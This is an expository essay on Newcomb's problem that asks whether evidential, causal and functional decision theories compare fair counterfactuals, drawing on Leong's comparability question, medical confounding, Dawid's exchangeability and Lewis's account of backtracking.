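# Must Counterfactuals Be Comparable? Newcomb's Problem and the Choice Between Decision Theories

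## The objection that one-boxers and two-boxers face different boxes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options would lead to. In the main theories, the agent constructs a scenario of what would happen if it took each option, evaluates how good each scenario would be, and takes the option with the best one. These scenarios are called counterfactuals because at most one of them will turn out to describe what actually happens. In everyday choices, the theories agree on the scenarios and therefore recommend the same option. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a predictor and two boxes. One objection in the debate over this problem is that some theories compare scenarios that cannot fairly be compared.

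### Four outcomes, two ways of weighing them

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is 90% reliable. Nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

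| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires the predictor's 90% accuracy to hold equally for people who take one box and people who take two. Overall accuracy of 90% would not be enough. If nine people in ten took both boxes, a predictor who noticed this could forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right 90% of the time. The opaque box would then always be empty, and there would be no argument left for one-boxing. Neal also rules out predictors who can see the future and agents who take later rounds of the game into account.

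The two established theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), both score an option by averaging over states. A state is a full specification of how the outcomes depend causally on the agent's act. David Lewis, who gave CDT this form in 1981, called it a dependency hypothesis, usually written K. This definition prevents errors like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, where a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed background fact when studying makes it more likely. Dependency hypotheses specify how studying affects the result. "I pass only if I study" is one of them, "I pass whatever I do" is another, and nothing the student does now affects which of them is true.

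Newcomb's problem needs only two such states. In one the opaque box is full, so that one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. In the other it is empty, and the corresponding amounts are nothing and $1,000. The theories then score an option A as follows, summing over the states:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × u(K and A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

Here u is the value of the outcome, measured for simplicity in dollars. The formulas differ only in how they weight each state. EDT uses the state's probability conditional on the agent's choosing A, while CDT uses its unconditional probability, which is the same for every option. According to Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, EDT recommends the act that gives the best news about the world, while CDT recommends the act that does most to improve it.

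For EDT, one-boxing is good news about the opaque box and two-boxing is bad news:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, the two values are equal when the predictor is 50.05% reliable, and any higher reliability favours one-boxing.

CDT needs a probability that the opaque box is full, and the story does not supply one. It turns out not to matter. Call the probability p:

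U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever p is, two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead. In the table, the bottom row is $1,000 higher than the top row in each column, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to timeless decision theory, also recommends taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and their agent chooses as if it were setting that output everywhere the function is computed. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate representation of the agent's decision procedure, so the two must agree, as two working calculators must agree on the same sum. When an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it therefore imagines the forecast changing to match. With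 a 90% accurate predictor, FDT gives the same expected values as EDT, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, but for a different reason. In FDT, the forecast matters because it depends on the procedure's output, and a correlation without that dependence would be ignored. The agent must also consider what would follow if a function had a different output from the one it has, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

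### Leong's question

Chris Leong's *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* starts from roughly that drawback. Leong posted it on LessWrong, a forum where FDT and related theories have most of their supporters. Leong thought that attempts there to say what counterfactuals are had arrived at logical counterfactuals, scenarios in which some piece of logic or mathematics is different, and then made no further progress. Leong proposed the easier question of when it is fair to compare two counterfactuals, whatever counterfactuals may be.

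An analogy with medicine motivates the question. A trial of aspirin proves little if the people who took the drug were healthy and most of the others had cancer. An agent who chooses between options by comparing scenarios seems open to the same criticism. At first, then, it seems that a decision theory can be reasonable only if the scenarios it prescribes are comparable.

Leong suggests that a causal theorist would likely object to the evidential or functional argument for one-boxing. The causal theorist would grant that one-boxers leave with about a million dollars more, but would call the comparison unfair because the opaque box is full for the one-boxer and empty for the two-boxer. Leong doesn't quote anyone who makes this objection, but it is close to a view of Lewis, who insisted, in a line Neal quotes, that the probabilities of the states must be unconditional.

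EDT values one-boxing $799,000 more than two-boxing. The probability that the opaque box is full rises from 0.1 in the two-boxing scenario to 0.9 in the one-boxing scenario, which adds $800,000 to the value of one-boxing, while the $1,000 in the transparent box counts against it. The causal theorist accepts that the choice makes the $1,000 difference but denies that it makes the $800,000 difference, much as a statistician refuses to credit aspirin with the good health of the people who took it. Without the $800,000, two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000.

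The objection remains even with a better predictor. Some philosophers hold that with a perfectly reliable predictor, the choice is simply between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Howard Sobel with the causal reply that an agent who takes one box is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both.

Leong's wording does not distinguish between two comparisons. In the first, a deliberating agent compares the scenario in which she takes one box with the scenario in which she takes both. In the second, an onlooker compares a person who took one box and found a million dollars with another person who took both and found a thousand. The objection to the agent's comparison is that her two scenarios differ in a fact that her act does not cause. The objection to the onlooker's comparison is that the two people had different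 opportunities. A philosopher could accept one of these objections and reject the other.

Leong lists four ways to resist the whole approach. One is to deny that there are any counterfactuals, which would leave nothing to compare. This has a serious drawback, because none of the three theories can be applied without a scenario to score for each option.

One could also accept counterfactuals but deny that they have to be comparable, and Leong gives two reasons why someone might. First, the demand for a comparable past seems to assume that acts cannot affect the past, and that assumption lacks support if there is no deep difference between forward and backward causation. Huw Price and Yang Liu defend a similar view in an essay that Gallow discusses, arguing that the agent should regard the decision as causing the earlier forecast. On their view, the agent can influence the contents of the opaque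 box, and CDT itself recommends taking one box. Second, perhaps only the agent's partial information has to be the same, meaning the information she has before she is told which act she performs. EDT meets this requirement because the agent conditions the same set of probabilities on each act in turn, so both scenarios have the same starting point even though they end up differing in what the box contains.

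The remaining two ways keep comparability but weaken its force. First, a theory might meet the requirement trivially. CDT changes only the act and leaves the past alone, so if comparability depends only on the past, the scenarios it compares are automatically comparable. As Leong notices, this can also serve as an argument for CDT, because requiring an identical past rules out almost every other theory. Second, there may be many notions of comparability, in which case we can't say what makes counterfactuals comparable until we say what the comparison is for. In a comment on the post, Vojta Kovařík leaned toward this view and suspected that most of the disagreements were merely verbal.

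The post ends with three questions. The first is why two scenarios are comparable in an easy case, where an agent can take a box containing something worth 5 units of utility or a box containing something worth 10. Almost nobody would dispute that they are comparable, but several facts could explain why. The contents of the boxes are the same whichever one the agent takes, anyone who comes along gets the same offer, and the agent regards both choices as possible. Because these facts all hold at once, one cannot tell from this case which of them makes the comparison fair.

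Leong's second question returns to Newcomb's problem. Most people on LessWrong think the causal theorist is wrong to reject the comparison between the one-boxer's full box and the two-boxer's empty one. Leong asks whether the two scenarios satisfy some other notion of comparability or whether the case shows that comparability is irrelevant.

The third question makes the second harder to answer. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT, on its usual reading, advises against smoking, since smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The common criticism is that this advice compares people predisposed to cancer with people who are not. Leong asks whether that criticism is correct and, if so, whether it also rules out the scenarios that timeless decision theory constructs in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer who thinks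 that one ought to smoke needs an account of fair comparison that allows the comparison in Newcomb's problem but forbids the one in the smoking lesion problem.

### If the objection fails

Leong's second question assumes that the causal theorist is wrong, which some groups are more likely to accept than others. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post about polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected, reports very large majorities for one-boxing in two of the forum's annual surveys. Polls of professional philosophers lean the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest round of a large poll of the profession, 1,071 respondents gave a view on the problem. About 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the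 problem well enough to answer.

The gap is much wider among specialists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post that breaks the figures down by field, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The post calls them "astonishingly wrong", which suggests how strongly the LessWrong and academic communities disagree.

These polls asked people what they would choose, not what they think of the objection. An evidential theorist may take one box while admitting that the two scenarios have different pasts, and a two-boxer may argue from dominance without using an analogy with drug trials. But anyone who takes both boxes for Lewis's reasons, as some people still do, will say that the $800,000 should never have been part of the calculation. Neal argues that taking both boxes is the rational choice with any predictor that people could build today.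 He makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which he thinks would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and Neal concludes that CDT would also advise taking one box in that case.

If the objection fails, there are two possibilities. Either the one-boxing and two-boxing scenarios are comparable in a sense other than the causal theorist's, or comparability places no constraint on decision theories, at least once the agent's model (the agent's representation of the situation) is fixed. These possibilities are harder to separate than they look. If someone defends the comparison with a notion of comparability so broad that any pair of scenarios satisfies it, comparability no longer constrains decision theories.

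There are at least four notions of comparability. Similar-groups comparability, which comes from medicine, requires that the people who receive a treatment and those who do not differ in nothing else that affects the outcome. Same-past comparability requires two scenarios to agree on everything that the act does not cause, including what is already in the boxes. Equal-opportunity comparability requires agents to face each possible situation equally often. Two-boxers rely on it when they argue that they end up poorer only because the predictor offered them less. Model-relative comparability, which Kovařík suggests, requires only that both scenarios be possible in the agent's model and consistent with what the agent has observed.

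Two tests help in judging a notion of fairness. The first is whether it rules out any decision theory. If it does not, no one can use it to object to one-boxing or to anything else. The second is whether one can state it without presupposing the theory it favours. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that tells an agent to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. A devotee of that rule could call a comparison fair only when the alphabetically earlier option wins. This notion of fairness would rule out CDT, EDT and FDT, but it would give their adherents no reason to abandon them.

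## What comparability does in a medical trial

Leong's aspirin trial goes wrong because the two groups differ in health as well as in treatment. To see how large the error can be, suppose researchers record who has no headache after two hours, and aspirin adds 20 percentage points to everyone's chance of relief.

| | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | 80% | 60% |
| Severe headache | 40% | 20% |

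Suppose also that 90% of the people who took aspirin had mild headaches, against only 10% of the people who took nothing. The overall rates of relief are then:

Aspirin: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

No aspirin: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

Aspirin accounts for only 20 points of the 52-point gap. The other 32 arise because the share of mild headaches is 80 points higher in the treated group, and a mild headache is 40 points more likely to clear up whatever the treatment. The "naive researcher" in *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* would credit aspirin with all 52 points. If the proportions were reversed, so that most of the aspirin went to people with severe headaches, 44% of the treated and 56% of the untreated would find relief. Aspirin would then seem to do harm, although it helps with both kinds of headache.

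Statisticians call this confounding. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, a confounder has one arrow to the treatment and another to the outcome. Sjölander (2026) gives the smoking lesion as a standard example in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Researchers can correct for confounding by comparing mild headaches with mild ones and severe with severe, then averaging the results using the same mix for both treatments. If half of all headaches are mild, the average relief rates are 60% with aspirin and 40% without, which gives the correct difference of 20 percentage points. Randomisation does much the same without requiring researchers to measure severity, because a coin toss tends to put similar proportions of mild headaches in both groups.

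### From other people's headaches to one's own

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2020) builds a general account of causal inference around the same example. A person with a headache is deciding whether to take two aspirins and wants to know how data about other people can help. She needs two probability distributions. P1 describes how long her headache would last if she took the aspirins, and P0 how long it would last if she did not. She assigns a loss to each possible duration, calculates the expected loss under each distribution, and picks the option with the smaller one. P1 and P0 serve the same purpose as counterfactuals in decision theory, though Dawid prefers to call them hypothetical, since neither contradicts any known fact while she is still choosing.

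She doesn't know P1 and P0, however. To learn P1 from people who took aspirin, she has to regard them as similar to herself in a precise sense called exchangeability. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) defines a sequence of observations as exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged. In the paper's example, a coin toss selects one of two urns that hold different proportions of black and white balls. Someone draws balls from the selected urn, replacing each one, while an observer watches without knowing which urn it is. For the observer, black followed by white is as probable as white followed by black. Yet the early draws help to predict the later ones, because they are clues to which urn is in use. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti generalises the example by showing that someone who judges a long series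 of observations exchangeable can treat them as independent draws from a single unknown distribution. A large enough sample then reveals that distribution.

The patient must therefore judge that the recovery times of the people who took aspirin are exchangeable with one another, and that her own would be exchangeable with theirs if she took aspirin. Dawid calls these conditions, together with the matching pair for the untreated group, post-treatment exchangeability. They are all she needs to fill in P1 and P0.

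Whether the conditions hold depends partly on what she knows. Evening headaches may last longer than morning ones. She can treat people with either kind as interchangeable if she doesn't know who had which, but not if she does. One commenter on Leong's post made a similar point, that the mismatched trial looks like a fair test until someone finds out about the cancer. The conditions can fail even when the two groups match perfectly. Dawid imagines a trial that admits only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches. It could measure aspirin's effect on such men accurately and still be a poor guide for a 20-year-old woman with a severe headache.

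The patient compares each group with herself, but Dawid argues that the two groups must also resemble each other. He uses Euclid's axiom that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another. If the patient resembles both the treated and the untreated, they must resemble each other. The resemblance can't be in their recovery times, because aspirin changes those. Dawid therefore considers everyone before treatment and supposes that they all take aspirin, or that none of them do. If their recovery times would be exchangeable in both cases, the group has pre-treatment exchangeability.

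A population can meet this condition and still yield misleading data, because of how people come to take one treatment or the other. Dawid separates the treatment selected for a patient, the "intention to treat", from the treatment the patient gets. The two normally coincide, but a nurse could withhold the tablets from a patient the doctors had picked to receive them. Suppose the doctors prefer to give aspirin for evening headaches. Learning that they picked a certain patient is then bad news about her headache, whether or not she takes the tablets. If learning the intention gives no such information once the treatment is known, Dawid calls the selection ignorable. Researchers cannot test this with the data, which include no patient who was picked for aspirin but did not get it. The best reason to believe the selection is ignorable is that a randomising device made it.

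Dawid expresses the same idea with a regime indicator, F, which records how people came by their treatment. F = 1 means that someone imposes aspirin, F = 0 that someone withholds it, and F = idle that people take whatever they would have taken anyway. Let T be the treatment taken and Y the outcome. The data can be used directly if Y is independent of F given T, which means that for each treatment t:

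P(Y given T = t, F = idle) = P(Y given F = t)

Researchers observe the left side, but the patient needs to know the right side. The two differ in the invented trial, where 76% of the people who chose to take aspirin found relief, but only 60% would if everyone were given it and half the headaches were mild. Among people with mild headaches, both sides are 80%. Dawid calls a variable like severity a sufficient covariate. Its distribution is the same whichever treatment is imposed, and selection is ignorable within each of its levels.

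### What is left to compare

In this account, comparability matters for estimating P1 and P0 from data. The choice itself needs only those two distributions. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, calls this point trivial but fundamentally important, and it holds for any loss function. Suppose a pharmacologist who understands aspirin perfectly gives the patient the correct P1 and P0. The patient then has no reason to care whether some earlier trial had matching groups, because she can't make the naive researcher's mistake of getting the distributions wrong.

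The two scenarios also don't have to share some hidden feature of the patient. Many statisticians write the recovery time as an average for the chosen treatment plus a personal error term, and assume the error term would be the same under either treatment. This lets them say how much longer this particular headache would have lasted without the aspirin. Dawid points out that his own model doesn't include this assumption. Two people could disagree completely about how the patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related and still agree on P1, P0 and what she should do.

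This suggests a reply to the causal theorist. An agent in Newcomb's problem does not have to extrapolate from a badly run trial, because she already knows the payoffs and how reliable the predictor is. If that is her model of the situation, then before she begins to deliberate she already has the information that comparability helps a medical trial provide, so the analogy with aspirin gives no reason to object to one-boxing.

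The reply is sound if the model already includes what would happen under each option. If the model includes only the joint probabilities of choice, contents and winnings, it doesn't settle which distributions should serve as P1 and P0. The evidential theorist takes them from the probabilities conditional on each choice, and the causal theorist does not. Similarly, a patient who knew only how often headaches, tablets and recoveries occur together could not tell whether to expect 76% or 60%. The causal theorist can therefore restate the objection without mentioning data, by saying that the evidential theorist has taken P1 and P0 from the wrong regime.

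### Newcomb's problem as a mismatched trial

We could treat a record of everyone who has faced the predictor as an observational study in which one-boxing is the treatment. The contents of the opaque box correspond to severity in the headache example. They have the same imbalance, because the box was full for 90% of the one-boxers and 10% of the two-boxers.

| | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Gain from one-boxing |
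|---|---|---|---|
| Box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Box empty | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| All players | $900,000 | $101,000 | +$799,000 |

One-boxers get $1,000 less than two-boxers in each stratum but $799,000 more overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and in a medical study statisticians would usually trust the strata. To adjust for the contents, they would average across the strata using the same proportion of full boxes for one-boxers and two-boxers. CDT's formula is this adjusted average, and EDT's is the crude comparison in the bottom row. If adjusting is right here, the aspirin analogy supports taking both boxes.

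However, adjusting is not always right. The student who reasoned that studying was wasted effort had split his situation by whether he would pass, and studying did look useless within each stratum. Medical researchers would make the same mistake if they adjusted the aspirin figures for how much pain people felt after one hour. Aspirin works by reducing that pain, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. A result within strata can guide action only if the treatment does not affect which stratum a person is in.

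Dawid thinks it is typically reasonable to treat a variable as unaffected by a treatment if its value is fully determined before anyone has to decide on the treatment. The contents of the box in Newcomb's problem meet that condition. Sjölander also relies on timing, and draws the problem with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast but no arrow from the act to the forecast.

A patient, however, can tell how bad her headache is, and once she knows that it is mild, her decision to take aspirin gives her no further evidence about its severity. Dawid assumes that the decision-maker could, at least in principle, measure a sufficient covariate for herself. The Newcomb player can't look in the box, so her choice remains evidence about its contents up to the moment she makes it.

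Neal describes a predictor whose method makes the two cases more alike. It sorts people into categories, by education or height for example, and uses records of how people in each category have chosen. In one example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Its forecasts are then correct for about 77% of one-boxers and about 77% of two-boxers. For a player who knows only this accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

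Now suppose she also knows her category and how the predictor treats it. Whatever she does, her box is certain to be full if she belongs to the smaller category and has a 13.9% chance of being full if she belongs to the larger one. Her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Her category is an ordinary confounder, and an evidential theorist can adjust for it as easily as a doctor adjusts for severity.

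Neal denies that this player faces Newcomb's problem. In a genuine case, nothing a player knows about herself may change her probability that the forecast is correct, given her choice. The case is not genuine for a philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only about her field of study and that almost all philosophy students take both boxes, because she can work out that the box is empty before she decides.

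Neal's condition is close to post-treatment exchangeability. If the player takes one box, she can expect what past one-boxers got, and if she takes both, what past two-boxers got. The conditions that let the patient fill in P1 and P0 then let the player use $900,000 and $101,000, which are EDT's figures. But the two groups differ, since most one-boxers had full boxes and most two-boxers had empty ones. Euclid's axiom does not apply here, because which group the player resembles depends on what she does.

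Two parts of Dawid's account therefore give different answers. Post-treatment exchangeability seems to permit the evidential theorist's figures, while the rule about variables determined beforehand supports the causal theorist's. The two never conflict in the headache case, because whether someone has a headache doesn't depend on a prediction about whether they will take aspirin.

### Whether one's own choice is an intervention

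The difficulty lies in the phrase "if she were to take aspirin". In a footnote, Dawid asks whether our uncertainty about the outcome when we suppose that someone takes aspirin is the same as our uncertainty once we know she has taken it. He assumes that it is and reports no serious dissent. This seems harmless for aspirin. In Newcomb's problem, someone known to have taken one box has very probably found a million dollars, but a two-boxer will deny that this shows what a player could expect if she were to take one box.

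Dawid's distinction between intention and treatment makes the disagreement easier to see. Let the intention be what the player is disposed to do when the predictor studies her. Suppose that the forecast depends only on this disposition and matches it 90% of the time, and that somebody could later force her to choose otherwise. Her expected winnings would be:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
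|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Disposed to take both | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The causal theorist compares the figures within a row, where taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. The evidential theorist compares the top left cell with the bottom right, where people do what they were disposed to do. If nobody interferes, all the players on record are in those two cells, just as every patient on record got the treatment the doctors had picked. A nurse could move a patient into one of the other cells by withholding the tablets. Nobody intervenes like this in Newcomb's problem, so the question is whether the player can move herself there simply by deciding.

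Dawid's framework doesn't answer that question. He lets the decision-maker choose freely among her actions and leaves external manipulation undefined, treating it as intuitively clear even though philosophers dispute it. He also says that the patient's own intention to treat need not be defined, because she cares only about the two interventions open to her. That simplification is sensible in medicine, but in Newcomb's problem it leaves out what the predictor studied.

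Glymour and Meek put this question at the centre of the dispute in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. In their sense, an intervention sets the act through a cause that is independent of the act's other influences, so it breaks the correlation between the act and the forecast. Stern (2019) explains in *Decision and Intervention* that an agent who maximises conditional expected utility follows causal advice if she represents herself as intervening, and evidential advice if she does not. The two camps could then accept the same rule of rational choice and disagree only about whether choosing is a kind of intervening.

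A Newcomb player has little reason to think that she is intervening. As Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices*, she knows that the predictor is usually right about players, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. Stern also suggests a reply for the two-boxer: a choice might be genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the situation, and the norms of rationality might apply only to genuine choices. The player should then decide as if she were intervening, even though she is confident that she is not. This asks a lot of her, because she would have to set aside the possibility she thinks most likely to follow a theory of agency that a one-boxer need not accept.

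Even that theory of agency may not be enough. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern describes two forecasters, one of whom is right about the weather in New Orleans and the air quality in Shanghai. The first gives both rain and bad air a chance of 80%, and the second gives both a chance of 40%. Someone who trusts them equally starts out 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, she should become about 67% confident, because rain is evidence that the first forecaster is right, even though she knows that neither place affects the other. Similarly, a player who is unsure of the chances could treat even her own intervention as evidence about the forecast. To prevent this, Stern requires her to be certain how likely she is to choose each option. For some stranger cases, Stern considers a stricter condition, that all the options have equal chances, which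 would exclude anyone whose upbringing or temperament inclines her one way. Stern accepts that readers who find such conditions too demanding may see them as the beginnings of an argument against CDT.

A philosophy blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that causal theorists should give up interventions. Suppose the player's disposition fully determines her choice, and the predictor errs only because it has imperfect evidence of the disposition. Nothing could then set her choice independently of it, so no intervention is possible, yet she still has a decision to make. In another version, random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes cause her to take one box. These would count as interventions in the technical sense, but she doesn't control them. The post proposes returning to Lewis's version of CDT, with the two strata as separate causal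 hypotheses, which yields two-boxing without mentioning interventions.

That is a workable way to formulate CDT, but it can't show a one-boxer that her comparison is unfair, because she rejects the unconditional weights. Similar-groups comparability does exclude some comparisons, including the naive researcher's 52 points, and a patient who knows how severe her headache is can see why without first choosing between EDT and CDT. But it excludes the one-boxer's $799,000 only if one already believes that the box is equally likely to be full whichever option she takes. The usual reason for believing this is that the predictor filled the box before she chose.

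## Must the two scenarios share the same past?

A player in Newcomb's problem cannot change what the predictor did yesterday. Under same-past comparability, she may compare only scenarios in which the predictor did the same thing. If the opaque box is full when she imagines taking it alone, it must also be full when she imagines taking both. The scenarios must also match in everything else her act does not cause, including the laws of nature and unconnected events elsewhere. This is the strictest of the four notions of comparability, and causal theorists have a detailed account of how to construct scenarios that satisfy it.

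### How Lewis keeps the past in place

Ordinary speech does not always follow the rule. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would presumably refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

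The second line of thought runs from the imagined act back to a different past and then forward again. Lewis calls this backtracking. A one-boxer reasons the same way if she thinks, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and filled the box." Lewis does not think backtracking is always a mistake, because he holds that conditionals about what would happen are vague. People usually resolve the vagueness, he thinks, by leaving the past as it was. On this standard resolution, Jim would swallow his pride and ask despite the quarrel. People switch to the other resolution when somebody offers a backtracking argument, but they soon switch back.

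Lewis considers building the fixed past into the meaning of counterfactuals through a rule that keeps the actual past, inserts the imagined act with as little disturbance as possible, and lets events unfold by the actual laws. He finds this rule too rigid because it would exclude time travel and precognition by definition. His own theory relies on similarity between possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when, of all the worlds where A is true, the ones most similar to ours are worlds where C is also true.

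Critics offered a counterexample. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button and the launch system was working perfectly. There would surely have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world where the signal fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis replies by comparing several kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button. He assumes that the laws are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them perfectly are exactly alike either at all times or at none. He calls an event that breaks our world's laws a "miracle".

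| How Nixon comes to press the button, and what follows | How the world departs from ours |
|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in his brain, and war follows | One small miracle, then a very different future |
| No miracle ever happens | A different past, however far back one looks |
| A small miracle makes him press it, and another stops the signal | Two small miracles, then a close but imperfect match, since fingerprints and memories remain |
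| A small miracle makes him press it, and a vast one erases every trace | A vast miracle, then a perfect match |

The theory gives the right answer about the war only if the first kind counts as closest. Lewis therefore gives top priority to avoiding large, widespread miracles, second priority to matching the actual facts perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and third priority to avoiding small miracles. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. With these priorities, the past stays the same almost up to the act, because a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but making the two match again would take an enormous one.

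Lewis chose these priorities to fit conditionals that people already accept, and he insists that this is the right way to proceed. His theory can therefore describe the habit of holding the past fixed, but it cannot show that somebody facing a predictor should follow it. It may not even describe the habit correctly. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues from the physics of irreversible processes that in many ordinary cases the analysis fails to produce a one-way dependence of later events on earlier ones. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, offers a rival analysis on which forward-looking and backward-looking conditionals can be true together.

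### From a fixed past to both boxes

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Their rule scores an option by the probabilities of the answers:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and A □→ O means that O would result if the agent did A. This is CDT in another notation. Each dependency hypothesis in Newcomb's problem is equivalent to a pair of such conditionals, one for each option. Lewis doubted that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. He held only that there is a fact about what the chances of the outcomes would be, as *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* explains. The difference does not matter here, because the contents of the box and the player's act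 together determine what she gets.

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out how Gibbard and Harper reach two-boxing. They call a state causally independent of a choice if it would hold given one act exactly when it would hold given the other. They say that the presence of the million is causally independent of the choice, because the money is already in the box or not. The box would therefore be equally likely to be full under either option, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

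This is the dominance argument stated in terms of conditionals. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment pairs it with an argument that goes back to Nozick. If the player could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing. She knows this without looking, so it seems she should do now what her better-informed self would do.

Gibbard and Harper's formula yields this result only if backtracking is banned. A player who allows backtracking thinks that the box would probably be full if she took it alone and empty if she took both. The formula then gives the same values as EDT.

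Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper should accept one-boxing anyway. He holds that a reliable predictor must be right in nearly all nearby possible worlds as well as the actual one. So in the nearest world where the player takes one box, the predictor has foreseen it, and likewise for two boxes. A causal theorist can reply that Dorst uses the wrong measure of nearness. If the player in fact takes one box, the nearest two-boxing world by Lewis's priorities has the same past, including the prediction, so the predictor is wrong there.

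Dorst also points out that two scenarios can differ in a truth about the past even when the act that separates them causes nothing to happen in the past. If someone's only chance to visit the zoo is today and she goes, then it was true a year ago that she was one year away from visiting the zoo. If she stays home, it was not. A same-past rule must therefore apply only to facts that are wholly about the past.

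With that restriction, CDT still passes automatically. EDT and FDT fail. So does nearly any other theory that recommends one-boxing, unless it holds, as Price and Liu do, that the act influences the forecast. Leong noticed that this could be used to argue for CDT.

Whether it is an argument depends on why anyone should accept the rule. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that English speakers often backtrack. A man who always gets exactly eight hours' sleep, and who rose at eight today, can truly say that if he had got up at six he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a reading that excludes backtracking. They can, but the stipulation only defines a quantity and does not show that a rational agent should maximise it.

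A one-boxer can also say that her two scenarios share something important, the accuracy of the prediction. According to *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019), two-boxers assume that if the player had chosen otherwise, the prediction would have been the same and so wrong, while one-boxers assume that it would still have been correct and so different. Someone who rejects CDT can make sense of the same-past rule, which makes it better than the rule that favours whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But a one-boxer needs a reason to hold the prediction fixed rather than its accuracy.

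### Two challenges to the ban on backtracking

Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that backtracking conditionals are the appropriate ones in Newcomb's problem. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, report his main complaint that the causal theorist's defence is circular. The causal theorist says the player should take both boxes because anyone who takes one would have done better by taking both. That is true only if the past stays fixed. If the forecast would have changed with the choice, a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would probably have found the opaque one empty. So the causal theorist relies on the non-backtracking reading to justify choosing by that reading.

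The complaint is fair, but it also applies to one-boxers. A one-boxer who says she would have been poorer had she taken both boxes relies on the backtracking reading. Horgan's argument removes one reason for the ban but doesn't show that deliberation should backtrack.

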